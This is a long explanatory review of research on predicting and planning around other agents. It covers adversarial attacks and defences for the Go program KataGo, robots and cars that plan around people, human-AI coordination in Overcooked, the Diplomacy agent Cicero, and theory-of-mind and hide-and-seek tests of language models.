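KataGo plays about as well as top professionals even without search. More search helped it against the attacker, but it still lost most games even when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. The attacker loses to amateurs, and training it took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

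KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so a rule to play cautiously when unsure would not have helped. Its assumption about the opponent only partly explains the loss, because it also misjudges the position on the board. Self-play may account for both errors, since copies of KataGo have little reason to build such rings against each other.

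The attacker's own opponent model also mattered. It won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other Go programs, whose moves it still predicted with KataGo's network. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine free stones. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage, and afterwards doubted he could do so consistently.

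### Defences for Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board by combining small local patterns, with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The table shows how often a newly trained ring attack won.

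| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games the new attack won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of the nine rounds produced a defender that usually beat the attackers it had already met. To beat that defender, a new attacker needed only a slightly different ring, which makes little difference to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. An attacker using it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

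The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move, but 4% at 4,096. Learning to defend against any fixed attack took little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. They also suggest letting the defender update while it plays. None of the defenders in these tests could do so, and a program with a fixed policy can lose to the same trick indefinitely.

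KataGo's official training run started moving to transformer networks in August 2026, and its developers describe the new networks as stronger than all earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that changing the network will by itself remove the weakness.

Another approach is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this and other two-player training methods on the fighting game Street Fighter. Almost all the resulting programs were harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. *GARIP* (2026) instead keeps a program's policy close to a running average of its past policies. This helped in games where ordinary self-play cycles through the same strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. In a board game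 without such cycling, ordinary self-play produced a program that was harder to exploit than GARIP's.

All these tests measure exploitability by training an attacker, so they can reveal a weakness but cannot show that none remains. For example, KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack.

### Robots among people

Planning for the worst opponent makes little sense in traffic, which is not a zero-sum game. The worst opponent for a merging car is a driver who wants to crash into it, and a car that planned for such a driver would never merge. Adversarial training has the same problem. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that in a cooperative game, an adversary rewarded for lowering its partner's score may sabotage the game, even though this lowers its own score too. If it does this whatever the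 partner does, the partner can't learn anything from it. For games with shared interests, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers the less extreme assumption that each of the other agents behaves as modelled with a set probability and otherwise does what is best for itself.

Even without an opponent, a planner can turn small forecast errors into a consistent bias. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of systems that plan with learned predictions, that planners can favour the actions whose outcomes their models predict too optimistically. Suppose the merging car passes five gaps, and at each the driver behind yields with probability 0.95. The software's estimate is equally likely to be 0.995 or 0.905, so it is right on average. The car takes the first gap whose estimate exceeds its threshold of 0.990. If the errors are independent, it finds such a gap 31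 times out of 32, compared with half the time if there were only one gap. It merges only on overestimates, at an average loss of 4.05.

The remedy is to act on the cautious end of the range, as Li and Huang's poker program does. If the software subtracts 0.045 from every estimate, the car waits at all five gaps.

Too much caution can stop a robot altogether. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, named this the freezing robot problem. The further ahead a robot predicts the movements of people in a crowd, the wider the range of positions each person could occupy. Suppose two people stand 3 metres apart, and the robot assumes each could move towards the other at up to half a metre a second. After t seconds, the gap certain to be free is 3 − t metres wide, so a robot that needs half a metre must get through within 2.5 seconds. If it starts 4 metres away and travels at 1 metre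 a second, it finds no safe path and stays where it is. New observations do not help, because the robot has not moved and is still 4 metres away.

Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions of each person would not solve the problem of getting a robot through a dense crowd, because the paths people would take if the robot weren't there may leave no gap. Pedestrians get through because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore propose predicting the robot's path and everyone else's together, so that the robot can plan on people adjusting to it.

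Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to driving in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Their car uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what a driver wants. It then predicts her best response to each possible plan and chooses the plan with the best result for the car. In simulation, the car cut in front of a driver to make her slow down, and edged backwards at a crossroads so that she would go first.

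Such a car relies on the driver noticing it. Suppose an attentive driver yields with probability 0.995 once the car starts to move over, but one driver in twenty isn't looking and doesn't yield. The overall probability of yielding is then 0.95 × 0.995 = 0.945, and merging loses 4.5 on average. The same assumption that lets the robot move through the crowd makes the car merge when it shouldn't.

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues let a robot learn how far to trust its model of a person. The robot predicts her actions with the Boltzmann rule and treats β, the assumed reliability of her choices, as unknown. When she does something that is unlikely under the model, the robot uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards low values of β. Its predictions then spread out, and it keeps further away from her.

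Suppose that walking straight on scores 1 higher for her than stepping sideways, and that the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to β = 5 and 0.1 to β = 0.5. It therefore predicts a sideways step with probability 0.04. She then steps aside to avoid a puddle that the robot can't detect. The probability it gives to β = 5 falls to 0.14, and its predicted probability of another sideways step rises to 0.33. She has to take nine steps straight on before the probability of β = 5 is back to at least 0.9.

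The robot can become more careful without detecting the puddle. But in a crowd, widening every prediction can bring back the freezing problem. The method also works only if surprises come early enough. The driver in the queue let in seven cars, as the software predicted, so nothing would have lowered the software's confidence before it merged.

### Keeping a safe option open

The robot in the crowd and the car that pushes in both have to commit to an action before they know what the other person will do. A contingency plan delays that commitment by starting with an action that is safe whatever the other person intends, then branching for the different things she might do next.

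Suppose the merging car's software gives a probability of 0.9 that the driver behind will yield. Merging at once is worth −9.1 on average and waiting is worth 0. The car can also indicate, match her speed and watch her for two seconds, with enough room left to drop back. The delay is worth −0.1. If she is going to yield, she eases off within the two seconds with probability 0.95. If she isn't, she may still ease off briefly for another reason, such as a road sign, and then close the gap. The car merges only if she eases off.

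| Plan | Failed merges | Missed chances to merge | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge at once | 10% | 0% | −9.1 |
| Always wait | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Watch first; 1% of drivers who won't yield ease off | 0.1% | 4.5% | +0.66 |
| Watch first; 5% of drivers who won't yield ease off | 0.5% | 4.5% | +0.26 |

Watching is worthwhile here even though neither merging at once nor waiting gains anything. An ordinary planner that compares only those two options would always wait and miss nine chances out of ten.

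The benefit depends on how well the driver's behaviour reveals whether she will yield. If 10% of the drivers who won't yield ease off anyway, seeing her ease off raises the probability of yielding only to 0.988, just below the threshold. The car should then wait whatever she does, and the two seconds of watching are wasted. A planner that underestimates this percentage can merge when it shouldn't, so a contingency plan still needs a good model of how people with different intentions behave.

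The car also has to keep the safe option available while it watches. At 20 metres a second, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. With 100 metres of slip road left, it can watch for 2.5 seconds before it must merge or brake. If its brakes respond half a second late, it has only 2 seconds. Without that delay, slowing to 15 metres a second before the last 100 metres cuts the stopping distance to 28 metres and leaves 4.8 seconds to watch. However, the car then has to merge into faster traffic.

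## Experiments with people

Researchers cannot inspect a real person's policy, so they cannot check a forecast against it. People also adapt to a system while it is modelling them, which can hide the faults of a poor model.

### Cooking with a stranger

An agent can safely plan for a perfect opponent in a zero-sum game, because it gains from any mistake the opponent makes, but it can't safely plan for a perfect partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give an example of each in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a result worth 8, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 1, the worst result available.

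The study tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns 20 points for the pair. The study used five kitchens with different coordination problems. In one, called Coordination Ring, the cooks get in each other's way unless they go round in the same direction.

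Some agents learned by self-play and others by playing with a changing population of agents. For a third kind, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained a neural network on half of the recordings to imitate them. The agent then learned to cooperate with this network. A second imitation network, trained on the other half, served as the test partner. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the test partner they struggled to match even the first imitation network.

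Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model did best in three kitchens. In the other two, it did about as well as the better of the remaining agents. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In Coordination Ring, those agents usually stuck to one direction and repeatedly collided with anyone going the other way until the person gave in. The agent trained with a human model tended to follow the person's choice of route when it was carrying onions.

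Carroll and colleagues also tested how well each model predicted what people did in these games, and the imitation networks predicted far better than the self-play agents' policies. The trained agent also did less well in two kitchens where the imitation was a very poor model of people. Both results suggest that the human model was the reason for the higher scores, which the scores alone would not show. A wrong human model can even make play worse. A planning program that searched for the best plan given one imitation got stuck in loops when it played with the other.

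The imitation network behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it encounters more varied situations, and its flexibility might instead come from that variety. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but they suggested training a single agent in many different kitchens to test it.

### More varied partners

Much of the later work on Overcooked has tried to provide varied training partners without human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which trains several agents by self-play, saves copies of each at earlier stages of training, and then trains a new agent to cooperate with all of them. The early copies are less skilled, so the new agent learns to work with partners of different skill. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained by self-play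 or with a human model, and people preferred playing with it.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with partners who differed in skill and habits but all wanted the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. The agent added onions anyway, which made mixed soups that were worth nothing. No training partner had avoided onions, so this is another case of a missing type.

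Another way to add variety is to train partners that follow different conventions, such as which way to walk round the ring. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested this with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, its agent was the only one to beat the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Fewer than half of the 5,000 situations that the agent met while playing with people (2,349) clearly matched one of the trained conventions.

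Newer tests have found more weaknesses in the older methods. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with simulated partners that do only part of the job. When one partner served soup but never fetched an onion, the self-play agent never put an onion in the pot either, so nothing cooked. Fictitious Co-Play agents also did little when a partner was already serving. The agent trained by *PopGen*'s method added about five onions a game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained its agent with a range of partners that play imperfectly. In one-minute games with 40 people, this raised scores and reduced collisions per delivery.

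In 2025, Jha and colleagues ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained one self-play agent in many generated kitchens, and it worked well with people. However, they could not get good results when they varied both the partners and the kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, managed this by also training the agent to predict the next state of the game. That state depends partly on the partner's move, so the agent has to learn something about the partner to predict it.

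Seventy-three people played with this agent and five other agents, in random order, in Coordination Ring and one other kitchen. This agent had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptive. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five had trained in both.

The new agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, though that is easy to do if chance means guessing evenly among the five possible movements. Its internal state carried information about how skilled its partner was, and with AI partners this affected what it did. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but turned to another pot, where the onion would complete a soup, if its partner was a beginner. With people, the skill level that Zhang and colleagues read from the agent's internal state loosely matched how much experience the participants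 reported.

It is less clear that predicting people raised the scores. Removing the prediction task lowered the agent's scores, but Zhang and colleagues tested this only with AI partners. The agent's predictions were more accurate for people who scored higher, but that may be because skilled players are easier to predict. The variety of training partners doesn't fully explain the result either. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the 2023 conventions method used more varied training partners than they did (0.429 against 0.299), yet its agent scored lower with people.

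### Predicting players who negotiate

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, who share a score, the seven players in the board game Diplomacy compete for territory. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) presented Cicero, a system from Meta's AI researchers that used a language model to negotiate and a separate planner to choose its moves.

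The planner began with a network trained on records of online games to imitate what people do, given the board and the messages. It then adjusted these predictions on the assumption that players also want to win:

probability of a move ∝ imitation probability × exp(expected value ÷ λ).

This is the Boltzmann rule with 1/λ in place of β, except that it starts from human habits instead of treating all moves as equally likely. Suppose the imitation network gives a probability of 0.8 that a player will support her ally and 0.2 that she will attack him, and that attacking is worth 1 more to her than supporting him. The predicted probability of an attack is 0.40 with λ = 1 and 0.97 with λ = 0.2, and it stays close to 0.2 when λ is very large. Cicero predicted all the players' moves together, since the value of each move depends on what the others do. It then looked for a good reply that was consistent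 with what it had told them.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It scored 25.8% on average, about twice its opponents' 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The score depends on tactics and conversation as well as prediction, so it doesn't show how accurately Cicero predicted people. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later ran about two dozen more games between people and Cicero. Cicero again outplayed the people, but the researchers attributed this to its strategy and found that it was poor at deception and persuasion.

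### Explaining people's mistakes

Cicero's planner treats departures from the best move as a mixture of habit and chance, but many mistakes have a more specific cause. For example, people playing the arcade game Lunar Lander often crash, apparently because they underestimate the strength of gravity.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method that infers a player's false beliefs about a game's physics. It assumes that the player chooses well given the physics they believe in, and searches for the physics that would make their actions most sensible. It calculates the probability of each action with the Boltzmann rule, using values computed under the believed physics instead of the real physics.

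The method requires data from several different tasks, with the player's goal known in each. If a player only ever aims for one landing site, everything she does is consistent with a belief that any action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine sites. In a separate simulation, a method that inferred goals and beliefs together did much worse, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

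Twelve people took part. The physics that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game. When a player pressed a control, the software used that slower physics to work out where she expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

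Better landings show that the inferred physics were useful, but they don't show that the players believed in them. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real physics and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. A slower game would also suit someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which may have made landing easier for anyone.

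In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied how people interpret planning mistakes. Their model assumes an agent that plans only a limited number of steps, carries them out and then plans again. The agent may also take an action by accident, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear".

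People watched animations of an agent trying to reach one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, where each key works only once. In one animation, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors on the way to the red gem, without collecting the keys it will need later, and gets stuck at the second. As soon as the agent opened the first door, viewers decided that it wanted the red gem, even though it could no longer reach it. A standard inverse-planning model, which assumes that the agent considers every route to the end, instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, which the agent could reach without a key. The new model made the same inference as the viewers.

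Across 16 animations, the correlation between the new model's probabilities and the average judgements of 18 people was 0.87. In the block-stacking task, with 27 people, it was 0.86. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly in step. For accidental actions, simpler models fitted people's judgements slightly better.

These figures measure agreement with observers. Alanqary and colleagues designed the animations, including the mistakes, so the study cannot show whether the model or the viewers would be right about a real person who had got stuck. They also tuned the model on the same judgements, although it did well across most of the settings they tried. Viewers could infer the goal despite a mistake without working out what the mistake was. When asked, they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time.

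A detailed account of how people decide may be wrong. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) tested the consequences in simulation, where the "human" driver was also software. A robot car had to move into the left lane to pass two trucks, ideally ahead of a human-driven car coming up behind. One version of the robot had a theory of mind, in that it used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how the driver weighed things like making progress and avoiding collisions. Another used a "black box", a neural network trained to predict her movements directly.

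Both models began with data from a driver alone on the road. The theory-of-mind robot merged ahead of her from the start because its model assumed she wanted to avoid collisions and predicted that she would make room. The network had no data on how drivers react to other cars, so it predicted that she would carry on, and its robot let her pass. Practice didn't help, because the robot kept letting her pass and never collected data on how she would react to a merge. It caught up only when the researchers added data from the best possible merges, and it then needed about ten times as much data as the theory-of-mind robot.

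Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver so that the theory-of-mind assumptions were false. For example, one driver had blind spots, another planned one step ahead instead of five, and an aggressive one wanted to stay in front of the robot. The black-box robot still didn't do better than the theory-of-mind robot, but this was partly luck. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot. The robot's planner looked only a short way ahead, which would normally have made it too hesitant, but the wrong prediction offset this, so the robot merged and earned more reward over the whole drive. The researchers had written the reward formula themselves, so the result doesn't show that cutting in front of an aggressive driver is a good idea. Swamy and colleagues expect that a black box would usually win with enough of the right data, and that in other tasks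 the planning and prediction faults could add up instead of cancelling out.

### Predicting the reply to a chosen move

A system choosing an action needs to know how a person would respond to each option. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, examined how often researchers test this. They looked for experiments in which the system or the experimenter chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored a forecast of that response. The forecast had to take the action into account and come from a model that had not already learned from the response.

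Predicting what follows actions in recorded data is a different task, because people choose their actions for reasons that may not be in the record. Jiang and Wang's example is a negotiator who concedes when the other side already seems ready to agree. Suppose half of all negotiations are going well and half badly. Whatever the negotiator does, the other person accepts on the next turn with probability 0.8 in the good ones and 0.2 in the bad ones. The negotiator can tell which kind it is from the other person's tone, which the transcripts don't record, and concedes in 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

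| How the move came about | Acceptance after a concession | Acceptance after repeating the offer |
|---|---|---|
| The negotiator chose it | 74% | 26% |
| A coin toss chose it | 50% | 50% |

A model trained on the transcripts would forecast a 0.74 probability of success after a concession, and further transcripts would confirm it. But an assistant that conceded every time because of this forecast would succeed only half the time, and its concessions would gain it nothing. In the usual notation, the transcripts can be used to estimate P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y given the history h and the move a. The assistant needs P(Y | h, do(a)), where "do" means that something outside the situation sets the move.

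A merging car that learns from recordings of human drivers has the same problem. If people usually wait for the other driver to nod before pulling out, and the recordings don't include nods, drivers in the recordings will yield far more reliably than they would to a car that pulls out without waiting for a nod.

Choosing moves at random removes this bias. Recording everything that influenced the choice can also remove it, as long as each move sometimes occurs in each kind of situation.

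Jiang and Wang classified 113 works published between 1999 and 2026, of which 106 reported an evaluation they could classify. The table counts each work's main evaluation.

| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| Whether the system achieved its objective | 40 |
| What follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responded to an action that the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

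Only two of the nine works in the last row also scored a forecast that met the conditions. Five offered partial evidence, such as a model's fit to data it had already learned from, and two didn't score a forecast of people's responses. One of those two, the study by Sadigh and colleagues of a car that plans around its effect on other drivers, measured how people responded to the car but not how accurately the car had predicted their responses.

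Carroll and colleagues, whose study is in the second row, scored predictions of people's actions, but these used only the current state of the game, not the move the agent was about to make. Zhang and colleagues' agent has a similar limitation, since it predicts a move that the person makes at the same moment as its own.

The audit also covered every experiment in 25 works on language models, and none met all the conditions. Only three of the works involved people taking part in an interaction or role-play. Another scored forecasts of what people said next, but in recorded conversations.

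Two studies did qualify. In the study by Soh and colleagues (2020), people watched a robot succeed or fail at randomly assigned tasks, and a model predicted how far they would trust it with other tasks. In the study by Mandel and colleagues (2014), an educational game chose its next teaching step at random, and models predicted what the learner would do. Jiang and Wang report that as predictions of new learners' responses improved, the teaching policy chosen using those predictions earned less reward.

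Better prediction can lead to a worse choice because the choice depends on how the model ranks the options. Suppose a hint helps 60% of learners and an extra exercise helps 55%. One model predicts 70% for the hint and 50% for the exercise, so it recommends the hint. A second model predicts 57% and 58%. It is more accurate for both options, but it recommends the exercise, which helps fewer learners. This is only one possible explanation, and it may not be what happened in Mandel and colleagues' game.

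The audit's counts describe its sample, and Jiang and Wang do not claim that the counts hold for the whole field. They found both qualifying studies only in a late search for such cases, so there may be others. They ignored secondary experiments outside the language-model works. They also loosened their written rule for including works after assembling the sample, but this did not add or remove any works. They used language models to propose the first classifications, and one author, who knew the hypothesis, checked them all. The other author independently graded the decisive cases and agreed on seven of the nine studies in the last row. The same two studies qualified under every alternative rule that Jiang and Wang tried.

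Jiang and Wang also propose an experiment to fill the gap. At a set point in a negotiation, a coin toss decides whether the system concedes an item or repeats its offer with a justification. Before the toss, a model forecasts the chance of acceptance for each message. To show that knowing the message helps, the model has to achieve a better Brier score than one that sees only the conversation. It also has to outperform a model that knows only each message's average acceptance rate, because otherwise the gain might come entirely from one message being more persuasive to everyone. The experiment covers a single reply, so a system could pass it and still negotiate a poor deal.

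## Tests of language models against known answers and known opponents

Most tests of theory of mind in language models use either a short story or a game against a program. In both designs, unlike in experiments with people, researchers know the right answer in advance because they wrote the character's beliefs or the opponent's policy.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Psychologists test young children with stories in which a character believes something false. In one, Sam finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside and reads the label. A child who says that Sam expects popcorn is reporting what is in the bag, not what Sam believes.

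Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 tasks of this kind to a series of language models. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them, roughly as many as children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 did better. For the popcorn story, it gave a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate.

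In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then changed the story so that Sam should no longer expect chocolate.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

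In another classic story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John would think the cat was still in the basket. But when Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, it again gave the basket a probability of 99%. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating, but an accidental extra space earlier in the story made it favour "chocolate".

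Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a program gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. However, some of the failures may not come from poor reasoning about minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, varied the transparent-bag story in small steps and concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents.

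Kosinski made the tasks harder in response to criticism. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each task has eight versions of a story, each with two questions, and a model must answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. Some versions are controls in which the character knows the truth. A model that always repeats the label passes the original popcorn story but fails the control in which Sam has already looked inside. GPT-3.5 now solved only 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, again comparable with six-year-olds. Under this strict scoring, a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would solve only 19% of the tasks.

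A common worry is that models have seen the test stories in training. The models Kosinski tested are unlikely to have memorised his stories, because a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021 and the models' training data ended before September 2021. The models could still have learned the general pattern from older stories.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. On standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones, models and people made almost no mistakes. The GPT models again did poorly on alterations like Ullman's, but 757 people also took the altered tests and failed on half of the alterations. Since people have theory of mind and still fail some alterations, such a failure is weak evidence that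 a model lacks it.

Their test of social blunders shows that a score can understate or overstate a model's ability. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and the test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored below people because it usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Llama 2 scored above people, but further tests suggested that it tended to say characters didn't know something whether or not the story supported this.

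### Newer benchmarks, and the limits of questions

False-belief stories soon became too easy to separate models from people, so researchers moved on to broader tests. In *ToMBench* (2024), which covers eight kinds of task, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% and people 85.4%, although GPT-4 did better than people on false beliefs. ExploreToM, which generates test stories by computer, was much harder, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored only slightly above chance, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Training on ExploreToM's stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but improvement after practice on similar stories doesn't show that a model would infer beliefs elsewhere.

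In 2026, Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models from five families. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that the larger models were more sensitive to what a character could know. The trend is encouraging, but the models tested were open ones, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither that result nor GPT-4o's measures today's strongest systems.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to research on animals, where a response that looks clever may come from learned associations. They want tests of language models to rule out such explanations one by one, as animal researchers try to do.

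Even a perfect set of test stories would leave much of what an agent needs untested. Each story supplies the relevant facts, and the question makes clear that someone's beliefs matter. In a game or on a road, an agent has to notice this for itself and infer the beliefs from actions. Its own choices also affect what it sees next, and the other agent may be learning to predict it too.

### Hide-and-seek with a programmed opponent

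Xie and colleagues designed their hide-and-seek experiments to test these abilities separately. The seeker gains 1 point in each round where the players' choices match and loses 1 otherwise, and the hider's scores are the reverse. The main tests of play used 20 matches of 50 rounds for each combination of model, role and opponent.

The most important opponents are programs that use recursive reasoning to a fixed level. At level 0, the program learns how often the other player chooses each place and allows for these frequencies to change. At level 1, it assumes that the other player is a level-0 learner and works out what that player expects it to do. At level 2, it keeps a probability that the other player is level 0 and a probability that it is level 1. All three update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose partly at random.

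In every round, the researchers can read the program's belief, which is the probability it gives to the other player's next choice, and the probability of its own next choice. For example, if a hider gives a probability of 0.7 to the seeker looking on the left, it will probably hide on the right. They can compare a language model's account of the opponent's belief with the first probability, and the model's forecast of the opponent's action with the second.

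Against the level-2 program, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged −13.5 points a match as seeker, winning about 37% of rounds. Tossing a coin would have won half of them on average, so the program must have been predicting the model. Xie and colleagues then trained the model on recorded games, showing it the best reply to each move the opponent had made. Its average as seeker rose to +2.3, and its average as hider, which had been −14.4, rose to −1.2.

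That large gain only brought the model to about the level of a coin toss. If the rounds were independent, luck alone would give an average over 20 matches a standard error of about 1.6 points, so +2.3 isn't clearly above zero. The model may have learned to predict the opponent, or it may have become harder to predict. Against a new opponent, the much stronger language model GPT-5.4, it averaged +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

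Larger models weren't consistently better either. Against the level-2 program, the version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters averaged −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the version with 72 billion averaged −13.0 and −16.1. Yet in one role, the larger model won 49 of the 50 rounds in every match against a program that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing. It could exploit that simple habit, but it lost to a program that was learning the model's own habits. More reasoning didn't help much in this game. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, won 48% of rounds as hider at low effort, 47% at medium and 48% at high.

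### Using a belief and inferring one

Better play did not come with accurate estimates of the opponent's beliefs. Xie and colleagues asked a second trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had also improved at the game, to report the opponent's belief in six recorded matches of ten rounds. Its mean squared error was 0.016, worse than the 0.011 from always answering 0.5. Further training that included the correct beliefs lowered the error only to about 0.015. This version had learned to write out a prediction before giving its action, while the one that went from −13.5 to +2.3 gave only its action, so the two results come from different versions of the model.

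Forecasts of the opponent's actions improved much more with direct training. The researchers trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-7B on the opponent's true probabilities. They gave it the opponent's type, parameters and the layout of its internal calculations, but not the current state of those calculations. On 60 new matches, the forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for always forecasting 0.5.

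When they removed this information and left only the history of play, most of the accuracy disappeared. They then continued training two versions on the same matches for the same number of steps. One version always received the information, and the other received it in half of the examples. The table gives forecast errors on another 60 matches.

| Training | Opponent's details supplied | History only |
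|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Details in every example | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Details in half the examples | 0.009 | 0.034 |

Practice without the details reduced the history-only error by about a third, compared with further training that always included them. Forecasts improved for the level-1 and level-2 programs but got worse for the level-0 program, and the level-2 forecasts still weren't clearly better than a constant 0.5. The forecasts were for recorded matches, so the researchers don't know whether the trained model would have won more rounds.

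The gap might simply be due to the model's small size, so Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4. They first checked that it could do the necessary calculations. When given the opponent's exact rules and its own previous results, it calculated the opponent's probabilities to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions.

Without the rules or the opponent's type, the language model did much worse. Over 24 recorded matches, its belief reports had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess. Asking it for the opponent's belief before the forecast changed the forecast error from 0.064 to 0.059, which could be chance. A predictor trained for this task had an error of 0.019 given the same histories, so the histories contained usable evidence, though the predictor had also learned from many other matches against these programs.

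The researchers then replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief with the correct value from the program. Across six matches, the model chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36, and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Correct beliefs saved about 0.3 points per decision on average compared with beliefs taken from other matches, so the benefit came from the content of the belief and not just from having a number in the prompt.

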